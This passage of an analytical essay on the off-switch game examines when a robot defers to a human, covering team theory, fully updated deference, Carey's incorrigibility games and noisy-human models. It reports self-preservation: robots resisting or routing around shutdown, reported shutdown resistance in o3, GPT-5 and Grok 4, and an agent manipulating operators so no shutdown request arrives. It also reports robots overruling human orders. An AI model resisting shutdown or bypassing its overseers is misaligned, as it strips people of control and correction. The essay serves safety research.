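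Dessein's condition resembles the one in the hotel example, where Rob defers if b is small compared with the uncertainty about U. In Dessein's model, the principal has control but lacks information, and chooses whether to hand the decision to a better-informed agent. In the off-switch game, the robot has control but lacks information, and the human is better informed. So in terms of knowledge and control, the robot corresponds to the principal and the human to the agent.

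Dessein finds that a principal who delegates usually does worse by keeping a veto, unless the conflict of interest is extreme, whereas the human's veto in the off-switch game is valuable. These results are compatible because Dessein's principal is less well informed than the agent, while the human in the off-switch game knows exactly which actions to stop.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) points out that these models usually assume the principal knows how biased the agent is. Because that is unrealistic for AI systems, the paper analyses delegation when both the system's alignment and its ability are uncertain. The hotel illustration avoids this difficulty only because it is about Rob's choice, and Rob knows the commission. Alice might not know it, in which case she couldn't tell whether Rob would ask.

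Aghion and Tirole study a different problem that conflict creates, which is that supervision can discourage effort. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss with formal authority can overrule the subordinate, but if she knows little about the available projects, she will usually approve whatever the subordinate suggests, which gives the subordinate real authority.

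Both of them can make an effort to learn about the projects. Let m be the probability that the boss becomes informed and e the probability that the subordinate does. An informed boss picks her own favourite project, so the subordinate's research affects the decision only when she is uninformed, which has probability 1 − m. If the subordinate's favourite project brings him a private benefit of v, he chooses his effort so that

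(1 − m)v = the cost of a small increase in e

The more likely the boss is to be informed, the less he gains by looking.

To illustrate how strong this effect can be with invented numbers, suppose that v is 90 and the marginal cost of e is 100e, so that e = 0.9(1 − m). The boss's favourite project is worth 100 to her, and the subordinate's favourite is worth 80 to her on average. If she never looks into the projects, he finds one with probability 0.9, and her expected payoff is 0.9 × 80 = 72. If she looks hard enough to be informed 20 per cent of the time, his probability drops to 0.72, and her expected payoff is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 0.72 × 80, or about 66. Being better informed therefore lowers her expected payoff by about 6, even before we subtract the cost of her own effort.

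Nothing like this can happen in the off-switch game. Alice's power to refuse doesn't discourage Rob, because Rob makes no effort and has no favourite project of its own. Alice also always knows U, so she has real as well as formal authority whenever Rob defers. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think Aghion and Tirole's model might apply to more advanced AI systems that act strategically. Such a system's beliefs about what the human knows could affect its incentives, including its incentive to share the information she would need to use the off switch well.

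### The theory of teams

Aghion and Tirole say their model departs from team theory by giving the members of an organisation "dissonant objectives". Team theory is the branch of economics that studies organisations without such conflicts. Marschak (1955) introduced the team in *Elements for a Theory of Teams* as a particularly simple form of organisation that economists could study first. He later developed the theory with Roy Radner, and they published *Economic Theory of Teams* in 1972.

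Radner (2018) defines a team as people who have the same interests but make different decisions and may have different information. Team theory is about who should have which information, who should make which decisions, and what rules they should follow. Radner places it between the theory of individual decisions and the theory of games. Groves distinguishes it from the study of incentives, because the members of a standard team have no conflict of interest and so there is no incentive problem. In his own paper, he examines how the head of an organisation could use pay to make employees with different interests behave as if they were a team.

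The off-switch game fits this description closely. Rob and Alice both want U to be as high as possible, Alice knows U, and Rob controls whether she can use that knowledge. A team theorist would look for the pair of rules with the highest expected payoff. In the hotel example, the best pair is for Rob to ask and for Alice to approve whenever U is zero or more.

The same is true of the wider family of assistance games. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines its game as one with identical payoffs. The paper contrasts this game, where misalignment arises entirely because the principal and the agent have different information, with principal-agent models, where it arises because human agents have desires of their own. The game can last for many steps, whereas *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* describes a team problem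 as a static simplification of such games.

In these longer games a human can teach the robot, which a gauge cannot do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a person and a robot make office supplies. The person first makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. If she thought only about her own two items, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. But the robot might then conclude that she strongly prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each, her items are worth only 1, but a robot that understands the hint will make 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.04 on her own items, and the robot's items are worth 3.2 more to both of them.

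So it can matter that the human is a player and not just part of the environment. But her choice is still about how to communicate with a partner who wants the same thing, and she doesn't need to motivate or restrain the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that finding the best pair of rules for such a game reduces to a problem with a single decision-maker. This is an imagined coordinator who cannot see the human's preferences, but who tells the robot what to do and gives the human a rule for turning her preferences into actions. For Rob and Alice, the coordinator would choose the same pair of rules as the team theorist, and would have no other decision-maker to conflict with.

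## Deference fades as the robot learns what the human wants

If the robot defers to get information, it should have less reason to defer as it becomes better informed. The formula for a normal belief shows how quickly the incentive shrinks.

### How fast the incentive falls

Suppose Rob starts with a normal belief about the hotel, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation σ of 30. Before proposing the booking, Rob finds clues to Alice's opinion, such as remarks she made about similar hotels. Each clue equals U plus a random error with a standard deviation of 30. After n clues, σ is 30/√(n + 1).

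| Clues so far | σ | Chance of harm if the best estimate is still 10 | Δ if the best estimate is still 10 | Average Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 37% | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| 8 | 10 | 16% | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| 35 | 5 | 2.3% | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 99 | 3 | 0.04% | 0.0003 | 0.06 |

Clues usually move Rob's best estimate as well as making it more precise, so the last column averages over all the estimates Rob might end up with. This average falls more slowly than Δ does when the estimate stays at 10, because clues sometimes bring the estimate close to zero, where asking is worth most.

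In the game, asking doesn't reduce Alice's utility, so even an incentive of 0.0003 is enough to make Rob ask. In practice, questions take up her time. If each one reduces her utility by 0.1 and Rob's best estimate is 10, he should stop asking once his uncertainty, σ, falls below about 5.8, when there is still a 4 per cent chance that the hotel would be bad for her. If each question reduces her utility by 1, he should stop when σ is about 10.7 and the chance of harm is 17 per cent.

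### A robot that is certain

Corollary 1 of the off-switch paper covers a robot that has nothing left to learn. If the robot's belief puts all its probability on a single value of U, then deferring is optimal if and only if the human is rational. To see why, let π(U) be the probability that she approves an action of utility U. For any human, rational or not, the incentive to defer is

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

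If the robot is certain that U equals some number u, this becomes

Δ = −u(1 − π(u)) when u is zero or more

Δ = uπ(u) when u is negative

If the action is good, the loss from deferring is the action's value times the chance that the human wrongly stops it. If the action is bad, the loss is the size of the harm times the chance that she wrongly approves it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues appear to have swapped these two cases, since their version would make Δ positive or zero for every human, which would contradict the corollary.

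Neither expression can be positive. If the human never errs, both are zero, so the robot is indifferent and has no reason either to resist being switched off or to protect the switch. If it expects her to make any error, it will act without asking when u is positive and switch itself off when u is negative.

Suppose Rob is certain that the hotel is worth 10 to Alice, but expects her to refuse by mistake one time in a hundred. Asking is then worth 9.9 on average and booking is worth 10, so Rob books without asking. If Rob's belief is instead uniform from −40 to 60 and Alice has the same error rate, asking is worth 17.74 and booking is still worth 10, so Rob asks. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* reaches a similar conclusion for several models of human error: when the human is fallible, a robot leaves its switch enabled only if it is uncertain.

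In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) simulated the decline over many rounds. In each round a human orders the robot to take one of ten actions, and she sometimes makes mistakes. Every action has ten features, and her preferences are weights on those features. The robot estimates the weights from all her orders so far, then takes the action that ranks highest under that estimate, whether or not she ordered it.

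As the robot learns what the human wants, it becomes less obedient, until it follows only the orders that are best for her. She does better with this robot than with one that always obeys, because it stops carrying out her mistaken orders. Milli and colleagues prove that the optimal robot always obeys if and only if the human is rational. So learning doesn't lead to disobedience by itself, but once the robot knows what the human wants, it no longer has a reason to follow orders she gives in error.

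### Learning from other sources

Rob might also learn about U from Alice's diary, or from reviews by guests with similar tastes. Call this evidence Y, and suppose that Rob sees it before deciding whether to ask. Rob's best estimate is then E[U | Y], and the best choice without asking is worth either that or zero, whichever is larger. Asking a rational Alice is still worth E[max(U, 0)] on average, so the average incentive that remains is

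E[max(U, 0)] − E[max(E[U | Y], 0)]

This formula gives the last column of the table above. Rob's incentive to ask Alice falls by exactly what the other evidence, Y, is worth to him.

Under a uniform belief from −40 to 60, asking adds 8. Now suppose Rob learns from a review whether U is above or below 10. If it is above, he can book without asking. If it is below, U averages −15 and Rob would do nothing, but Alice would approve one time in five, with an average gain of 5, so asking is worth 1. The two cases are equally likely, so asking now adds 0.5 on average, and the review provides the other 7.5.

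Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that an important limitation of their model is that the human's decision is the only source of information about the objective. If the robot had another source, they write, it might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

Under the rules of the game, disabling the switch is never better than deferring to a rational human, because her reply already secures max(U, 0). Disabling it can help only if asking lowers the payoff, if she makes mistakes, or if the robot could use what it learns to do something better than either acting or switching off.

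Other sources cannot always replace the human either. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of systems built on language models, notes that looking things up cannot settle what a user meant by an ambiguous request. The robot can also know the human's preferences perfectly without knowing U, because U depends on facts as well. Rob might know exactly what Alice likes in a hotel but not that she has cancelled her trip. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note in a footnote that a robot that lacks some key fact may choose a course that the human knows to be disastrous.

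### The problem of fully updated deference

A robot that has options besides acting or switching off has a stronger reason to avoid shutdown. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* makes this argument, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has defended it against Russell.

Suppose a robot thinks three utility functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃, are equally likely to be right. No outcome is close to the best for all three. The robot believes that humans know which function is right, at least in the sense that they would score fairly well on it if left to themselves. It starts to pursue U₁, sees its programmers approaching the off switch, and concludes that U₁ is wrong and that U₂ and U₃ each have a probability of one half.

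The numbers in the table are invented. An outcome scores 100 if the robot chooses it for the right function and 0 if the robot chooses it for the wrong one. Humans acting without the robot would score 70.

| Option | Score if U₂ is right | Score if U₃ is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue with U₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch to U₂ | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Switch to U₃ | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Compromise between U₂ and U₃ | 50 | 50 | 50 |
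| Shut down and leave it to the humans | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Avoid shutdown, learn which is right, then pursue it | 95 | 95 | 95 |

Without the last row, the robot would choose to shut down because the humans, though less capable, know what to aim for. This advantage would be greater with more candidate functions, since a compromise that divided the robot's effort evenly among a thousand of them would score only 0.1.

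If learning takes away 5 points, as in the last row, the advantage disappears, because the robot can reach 95 by staying on and finding out what the humans know. This is the same reasoning as in Good's theorem, but here the robot has to stay on to make the observation, whereas in the one-round game it had to leave its switch working.

This reason to resist applies before the robot has learned anything. The robot only has to foresee that it could learn later, and that being off would prevent it from using what it learned. In the example, it doesn't yet know whether U₂ or U₃ is right, but it can already work out that staying on will be better either way. So a designer cannot rely on the robot to defer for as long as it is uncertain.

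Making the robot believe that it cannot find out which function is right would not keep it deferential, as Arbital explains. The robot defers only if it believes that what humans do depends on which function is right, and in that case it can learn by watching them. If humans would behave the same way whichever function was right, and their behaviour scored fairly well on all of them, the robot could probably find an action that scored better on all of them. If no observation could reduce its uncertainty, it would maximise the average of the functions, as if it had a single fixed goal.

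### Whether a well-informed robot needs a switch

One reply is that there's nothing wrong with a robot that stops deferring because it knows what people want. Hadfield-Menell told Filan in the AXRP interview that if the designers had set up the learning correctly and the robot was really no longer uncertain, they arguably wouldn't need an off switch. He added that people's preferences may change, in which case the robot would always have more to learn.

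Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) includes a short exchange in which Russell gave a different reply. (CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's research group at Berkeley.) Russell treats "do nothing, keep observing" as just another action the robot can propose. The humans might have good reason to refuse it, for example if the robot is blocking a railway line or using scarce resources, and if the robot thinks this is possible, it should let them decide. Russell sees no problem if observing is guaranteed to be harmless.

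In the formula Δ = min(G, L), L is the expected harm of staying on. In the table, staying on scores 95 against 70 under both functions, so L is zero and the robot gains nothing by letting the humans decide. If it thinks there is any chance they would stop it by mistake, it does better to resist. Russell's robot thinks staying on might be harmful, so L is positive. Both conclusions follow from the same mathematics, and the dispute is about what the robot would believe.

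Russell argues that a robot could become certain of a very bad utility function only if its designers had given zero probability to the right one, which they should never do. If they excluded the right function but included one that differed from it by 0.1 per cent, people would probably still be far better off with the robot than without it.

Yudkowsky answers that the robot can stop asking before it is certain, once more information isn't worth the effort of getting it. He expects any learning rule people can currently write to leave the robot far from human values at that point. A robot with a perfect rule would be safe to leave running, but even it would not let people shut it down or edit it. According to Astral Codex Ten, the disagreement depends on whether the robot could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct.

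### Robots with the wrong model

A robot of this kind is easy to construct, and Carey (2017) does so with a series of small games in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning). The human's preferences depend on a parameter θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability and which only she knows. The robot can take a safe course worth 1 or a risky course worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. But there is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has made a sign error, so that the robot values the risky course at 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54.

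A robot with this error takes the risky course whatever the human tells it, because 2 and 54 are both more than 1. It is still uncertain about θ and has the correct prior, but the risky course looks better under every possibility it considers. In 5 per cent of games the error coincides with a θ of 1, and the human loses 50. This lowers her average result by 2.5, and she can never gain more than 2, so she should expect to lose whatever orders she gives.

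Carey then lets her order a shutdown, worth 0, partway along the risky course. A robot with the error ignores the order. Under its model, no value of θ could make shutdown the right choice, and it assumes that she occasionally makes random mistakes, so it treats the order as one. The incentive to defer in Theorem 1 is calculated from the robot's own beliefs, so the human isn't protected when those beliefs exclude the truth.

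Carey's next robot is hard-coded to obey the shutdown order. The human can now achieve an average of 0.9, since a working robot takes the safe course and a faulty one shuts down. But if a faulty robot can take a route on which the order would never reach it, it will.

The designers could reward the robot for shutting down, but a large reward makes even a working robot shut down instead of doing its job. If they match the reward to what the robot expects from carrying on, a faulty robot still avoids the order whenever doing so brings even a slight benefit. Carey prefers a small shutdown module that engineers can check and that works even when the rest of the system is wrong.

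Carey chose the sign error for simplicity, but a less obvious mistake can have the same effect. Milli and colleagues gave some of their simulated robots models that left out features the human cared about. Suppose Rob knows only about price and distance, and Alice chooses a hotel that is worse on both because it has step-free access. No weights on price and distance can explain her choice, so Rob will overrule it. In the simulations, robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features were more obedient and still did better than one that always obeyed, so Milli and colleagues recommend including too many features rather than too few.

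They also suggest a way for a robot to detect missing features. It obeys the first ten orders and checks whether they fit its model. If they don't, it keeps obeying. Carey objects that the check relies on the robot's model. A robot that could not tell a good action from a bad one might record both as the same action, conclude that it had predicted the human perfectly, and then take the bad one.

Correction can also fail when the robot's prior includes the truth. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) describe a person and a robot who take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. At one point, placing a block at the side is the only sensible move for the shape the person wants, but it is also one of two sensible moves for the other shape. If the robot gives her shape a probability of b before she makes this move, seeing it raises the probability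 to 2b/(1 + b).

When b is less than a third, the new probability is still below a half, so the robot completes the wrong shape. If she places her block on top instead, the robot puts one at the side, which also completes the wrong shape. She therefore cannot correct the robot in time if it is more than two-thirds confident of the wrong goal.

This happens because the robot assumes the human moves as if she were working alone. A robot that expects her to choose moves as signals can work out her goal from a single move, whatever its initial belief. So how long the robot remains correctable depends on how it interprets people's actions as well as how uncertain it is.

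### Keeping the robot uncertain on purpose

If deference fades because the robot learns, designers might try to keep it more uncertain than the evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a version of the game in which a designer programs a robot for an unknown customer. The value of U follows a bell curve across customers, and each customer gives the robot a noisy estimate of it. The designer can make the robot treat these estimates as less reliable than they are.

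Making the robot more uncertain strengthened its incentive to defer. But the robot was most useful to customers when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified, and more uncertainty than that made it less useful. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

The number of actions matters because a robot has to decide what to propose before anyone can approve it. Suppose one of ten hotels is worth 30 to Alice and each of the others is worth −20. If Rob has good evidence about which one she would like and trusts it, Rob proposes that hotel and she gains 30. If Rob disregards the evidence and proposes a hotel at random, she refuses nine times out of ten, which protects her from any loss but leaves her with an average gain of only 3.

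Exaggerating Rob's uncertainty also delays the decline in deference but doesn't prevent it. In the earlier example, Rob needed 8 clues to bring σ down from 30 to 10, and 99 to bring it down to 3. If the designer makes Rob assume that the errors in the clues are twice as large as they are, Rob needs four times as many clues, 32 and 396, but σ will still fall to those levels if Rob keeps receiving clues.

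### Evidence from current AI systems

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied an AI system's uncertainty about what someone wants and measured whether the system then accepts being switched off. The nearest experiments measure either whether a system asks for clarification or how it responds to shutdown.

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied the rule for deciding when a question is worth asking to language models. The model estimates how likely each possible user intention is and simulates the user's answers to a question. It asks only if the expected improvement in its final choice outweighs the burden of asking. In tasks that included diagnosing illnesses and choosing flights, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

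The method worked less well when the penalty for asking questions was larger. In one set of guessing games with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, it scored 5.01 against 3.65 for the best alternative when each question lowered the score by 0.05. When each question lowered the score by 0.20, it scored −0.96, while a model that asked nothing would have scored 0. Dong and colleagues also found that the models' probabilities were less accurate for diagnoses than for animals, and such errors could explain why the method sometimes asked too many questions. The experiments varied the stakes and the penalty for asking, and the user could not stop the model.

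Shutdown experiments have varied the instructions instead. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) reviews a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models solved maths problems and learned partway through that continuing would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. Instructing them to comply reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. In a Google DeepMind follow-up, three leading models stopped resisting once the researchers explained how or why to shut down.

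In these tests the models complied more when they were less uncertain about what the user wanted. This doesn't contradict the off-switch result, because the clearer instructions indicated that the user preferred shutdown, which in the game lowers the expected value of continuing. A test of the theorem would have to change the model's uncertainty without changing its best estimate of that value.

Tests like these would also miss the behaviour that Yudkowsky predicts. Biyani and colleagues point out that their test starts only when a shutdown request arrives, so an agent that manipulated its operator into never sending one would count as fully compliant. They suggest giving agents a way to influence whether the request comes.

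## Deference when the human is a poor source of information

A robot's incentive to defer depends on both how uncertain it is and how well the human makes decisions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. In their view, a car that offered its passenger a prominent off switch would be acting irresponsibly. The car is already fairly sure that it should drive safely, and a toddler could hardly tell if something were wrong with the driving. The problem is the toddler's limited reasoning, so the same argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

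### A human who makes mistakes

To study this trade-off, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues replace the rational human with a noisily rational one, who approves an action of utility U with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

The error parameter β has the same units as U. When β is close to zero, Alice almost always decides correctly, and as β grows, her answer approaches a coin toss. In between, she makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If β is 20, she has a 95 per cent chance of approving a hotel worth 60 to her, but only a 62 per cent chance of approving one worth 10.

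Her mistakes do limited harm on average because she is less likely to make large ones. A mistake reduces utility by |U| and happens with probability 1/(1 + e^(|U|/β)), so the expected loss is never more than about 0.28β. At β = 20, she loses at most 5.6 on average, whatever the decision is about.

Suppose Rob thinks the hotel is worth 60 to Alice with probability 0.6 and −40 with probability 0.4. Booking without asking is worth 36 − 16 = 20 on average. The table shows how the value of asking falls as Alice's answers become noisier.

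| β | Chance she approves if U = 60 | Chance she approves if U = −40 | Value of asking | Incentive to ask (Δ) | Average U after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% | 36 | 16 | −40 |
| 20 | 95% | 12% | 32.4 | 12.4 | −32.5 |
| 60 | 73% | 34% | 20.9 | 0.9 | −2.1 |
| 70 | 70% | 36% | 19.5 | −0.5 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 65% | 40% | 16.8 | −3.2 | 7.0 |
| Very large | 50% | 50% | 10 | −10 | 20 |

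Rob stops asking when β reaches about 66. The last column shows why. At β = 60, a refusal still means that the hotel is probably a bad choice on balance. At β = 70, so many of Alice's refusals are mistakes that the hotel is worth booking even after she has said no. Rob still learns something from her answer, but not enough to change the best choice, so the information is worth nothing. Because Rob has to carry out her answer, asking does more harm than good above that threshold.

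There is a simpler way to describe the same comparison. If Rob books without asking, Rob's own mistakes cost 0.4 × 40 = 16 on average. If Alice decides, her mistakes cost 3.6 on average at β = 20 and 19.2 at β = 100. The incentive to defer is the difference:

Δ = average cost of the robot's mistakes − average cost of the human's mistakes

The first term, min(G, L) in the earlier notation, is what the robot loses by making its best choice without asking. If the human is rational, the second term is zero and the formula reduces to Theorem 1. The formula holds for any belief and any pattern of human error.

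It also explains why the car shouldn't defer to the toddler. Suppose the car gives a 99 per cent chance that driving on is worth 60, and a 1 per cent chance that a fault makes it worth −40. If the car decides for itself, it loses 0.4 on average through its mistakes. If it asks a toddler with a β of 100, it loses 21.2 on average, mostly because the toddler stops it when nothing is wrong. With an adult whose β is 20, it loses 2.9, so it shouldn't ask this adult either, although Rob would ask the same person about the hotel. The car would need someone with a β of about 12 or less.

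### The two terms of Theorem 2

Theorem 2 extends the earlier formula for a normal belief, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, to humans who make mistakes:

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C)

Here π′, the slope of π, measures how strongly the chance of approval responds to U, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess.

The proof uses a property of the normal distribution:

E[Uπ(U)] = μE[π(U)] + σ²E[π′(U)]

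The left side is the value of deferring. If μ is positive, the alternative is to act, which is worth μ. Subtracting it leaves σ²E[π′] − μ(1 − E[π]), and 1 − E[π] is the chance that she stops the action. If μ is negative, the alternative is to switch off, which is worth zero, and μE[π] is −|μ| times the chance that she approves. Both cases give the formula. (The published proof sketch has the two cases the wrong way round, but its result is correct.)

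The first term, σ²E[π′], equals the covariance between approval and U, which measures how much the two vary together. The formula also works for other beliefs, including the two-outcome hotel, if the first term is written as the covariance. At β = 20 the covariance is 20.0 and the second term is 7.6, and their difference is the 12.4 in the table. At β = 100 the two terms are 5.9 and 9.0. Alice overrules Rob only slightly more often at the higher β. The incentive disappears mainly because her decisions depend much less on whether the hotel is good.

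For a noisily rational human, the average slope is

E[π′] = E[π(1 − π)] / β

The product π(1 − π) is largest when she is equally likely to say yes or no, and close to zero when her answer is almost certain. The robot therefore gains little from deferring to someone who refuses almost everything. It also gains little from deferring to someone whose answers vary mostly at random.

When μ is zero, the second term vanishes and the robot defers however large β is. It expects acting and switching off to be equally good, so it loses nothing by letting a very unreliable human choose, and it gains if the human has even a slight tendency to choose well. If approval became less likely as U rose, the first term would be negative and the robot would never defer. The human's answers would still be informative, and the robot would benefit from doing the opposite, but the game doesn't allow that.

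### Other patterns of error

People don't always make fewer mistakes when the stakes are higher, and the formula applied earlier to the gauge doesn't assume that they do. It comes from *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, in which Tobias Wängberg and colleagues replace the normal belief and the noisily rational human with five statistics: the probability that U is zero or more, the average of U when it is zero or more and when it is negative, and the probability that the human decides correctly in each case.

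The two kinds of mistake need separating because they do different amounts of harm. The next table uses the same two-outcome belief as before, and each version of Alice in it misjudges 30 per cent of hotels.

| Alice's habit | Correct when the hotel is good | Correct when the hotel is bad | Value of asking | Incentive to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too lenient | 100% | 25% | 24 | 4 |
| Equally fallible either way | 70% | 70% | 20.4 | 0.4 |
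| Too strict | 50% | 100% | 18 | −2 |

Rob should ask the lenient Alice, who blocks a quarter of the bad hotels and none of the good ones. Rob shouldn't ask the strict Alice, because she blocks half of the good hotels. Good hotels are more likely than bad ones, and the benefit of a good one is larger than the harm of a bad one. A robot that knew only how often Alice is wrong couldn't tell these two cases apart.

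The five statistics are slightly less general than Wängberg and colleagues suggest. They give the exact value of deferring if the human's chance of misjudging an action depends only on whether the action is good or bad. But a noisily rational human mostly misjudges actions that hardly matter. If U is uniform from −40 to 60 and β is 20, the five statistics give a value of 11.9 for deferring, but the true value is 13.7. To correct this, the robot would have to weight each mistake by the utility it loses.

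Wängberg and colleagues also call the game non-cooperative, but this does not support the agency explanation, because the conflict exists only in how they represent human error. They represent a human who errs as a rational player who sometimes wants the opposite of what is good for her, so in some branches of the game one player's gain is the other's loss. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, criticise this as an unrealistic picture of a fallible person. The representation is mathematically harmless, since choosing wrongly between two options means choosing the worse one. The robot's payoffs would be the same if a faulty gauge took the human's place.

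### Learning from a fallible human's orders

In the off-switch game, the human's errors affect one decision. If she gives many orders, her errors also affect how much the robot can learn about her. In simulations, Milli and colleagues measured this effect by the autonomy advantage, the average extra utility the robot gets compared with following every order.

A robot can do better than one that always obeys only if it sometimes disobeys. Milli and colleagues prove that the best robot acts on the average of its beliefs about the human's preferences, and that its expected advantage over an obedient robot is never negative if its model of her is right. As she gives more orders, this advantage rises to the full loss from obeying her mistaken orders.

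A noisier human therefore leaves the robot more to gain in the long run, but the robot takes longer to gain it because it learns less about her preferences from each order. In the simulations, the robot's advantage with very noisy humans started lower and ended higher than with less noisy ones.

These results assume that the robot has a correct model of the human. Milli and colleagues also tested what happens when it has the wrong value of β. The error makes no difference to a robot that uses maximum likelihood, which means choosing the preferences that would make the human's past orders most probable. If it doubles its assumed β, the weights it infers for price, distance and so on all double, so its ranking of the actions stays the same. The robot that would be optimal under the right model is less robust, because it weighs her orders against its prior, and β determines how much the orders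 count.

A robot that uses maximum likelihood also follows a human's first order as long as some set of preference weights would make it the best choice, whereas a robot with a strong prior might dismiss the order as a mistake. The only first orders the maximum-likelihood robot might not follow are those that no weights could explain, such as Alice's choice of the hotel with step-free access.

In the off-switch game a wrong β does matter, because Rob has to predict how much harm Alice's mistakes will do before hearing her answer. If Rob assumes a β of 100 in the two-outcome example when Alice's is really 20, Rob books without asking, and she loses 12.4 on average compared with being consulted. If Rob assumes 20 when the truth is 100, Rob asks and she loses 3.2, so overrating Alice is safer here than underrating her. Milli and colleagues use a different argument to reach a similar recommendation,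 that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders but should err on the side of obedience until their models are reliable.

### Learning first, then deciding whether to ask

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* models a robot that learns from a fallible human and decides whether to defer to her. The human first sends a message listing her preferences between pairs of options, which in the paper's example are risottos with different amounts of butter. The robot uses these comparisons to estimate how much she likes each amount and how uncertain each estimate is. It can then replace her usual recipe with a new one, keep the usual one, or let her choose. Random errors affect both her message and her final choice, so she tends to confuse recipes that she likes almost equally.

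The main result covers four cases.

| | Robot certain of her utility | Robot uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Human never errs | Deferring is as good as the best alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
| Human sometimes errs | Deferring is never optimal | Deferring is optimal if her choice has at least as high an expected utility as the robot's |

In this paper, the robot's uncertainty comes from a learning method, whereas the original game assumed it. The paper also considers a human who reliably spots large differences but cannot tell similar options apart. A robot that is certain of her utility then has no reason to avoid asking her unless the options are too close for her to distinguish. If each message carries a penalty, a robot that is certain never defers, even to a human who makes no mistakes.

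The paper tests the result with 1,000 simulated humans, each of whom sent 30 noisy preferences. Three robots kept some measure of their uncertainty about the human's utility, and all three sometimes deferred. A fourth kept only its best estimate of that utility, as an ordinary neural network would, and never deferred. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers shouldn't build assistants on models that produce only point predictions.

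This is consistent with Milli and colleagues' finding that a maximum-likelihood robot, which also keeps a single estimate, is especially obedient at first. Their robot receives the order before it acts, so the order can change its estimate. In the signalling game, the robot has to decide whether to let the human choose before it knows what she would say, and a robot that ignores its own uncertainty expects no gain from letting her choose.

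Benavoli and colleagues add that choices that look like mistakes can instead come from having no overall preference. Someone who cares about both price and comfort may not prefer either a cheap hotel or a comfortable one overall. If she has to pick one on a questionnaire, she may choose one today and the other tomorrow. A robot that assumes she has a single scale of value will interpret this as noise. By the logic of Theorem 2, it may then consult her less about those choices. Benavoli and colleagues recommend letting people say that they can't compare two options.

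### A right to decide

In all these models, the robot consults the human only if her decisions are good enough. Many people would object that Alice has the right to choose her own hotel, even if she chooses badly.

The law often takes this view. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, presumes that people can make their own decisions and forbids treating a person as unable to decide "merely because he makes an unwise decision". According to its explanatory notes, someone with the necessary ability has "the right to make irrational or eccentric decisions". The Act does set a minimum level of ability, and a toddler would fall below any sensible minimum. But its test concerns the person, whereas under Theorem 2 the robot can stop deferring to the same adult merely because it has become more confident.

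Philosophers have a similar dispute about political authority. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz argues that authority is justified by the service it provides to those subject to it. As Darwall (2011) describes this view in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, one person normally has authority over another if the second would act better on their own reasons by following the first person's directives. The off-switch game is close to a mathematical version of this. The robot's reasons come from U, and it follows Alice only if this serves U better than relying on its own judgement. Darwall objects that better results are the wrong kind of reason for authority. An investor might do better by following an adviser's instructions, but this doesn't give the adviser a right to the investor's obedience.

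The converse mistake is to infer that whoever knows best should be in charge. The philosopher David Estlund calls this the expert/boss fallacy in an essay for Cato Unbound (2006), and asks the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Rob may be right that Alice's refusal is a mistake, but that alone doesn't show that he may book the hotel anyway. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) applies this point to political decisions by AI. Legitimate authority has to be conditional on people's consent, and the paper questions whether it could remain so if nobody felt qualified to resist a system that everyone considered superintelligent.

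One reply is to include Alice's interest in deciding for herself in U. Suppose U falls by 5 if Rob bypasses her. Booking without asking is then worth 15 instead of 20, so Rob asks her even at β = 100, where asking is worth 16.8. But this treats her right as a preference that other gains can outweigh. If her answers were no better than a coin toss, asking would be worth only 10, and Rob would bypass her again.

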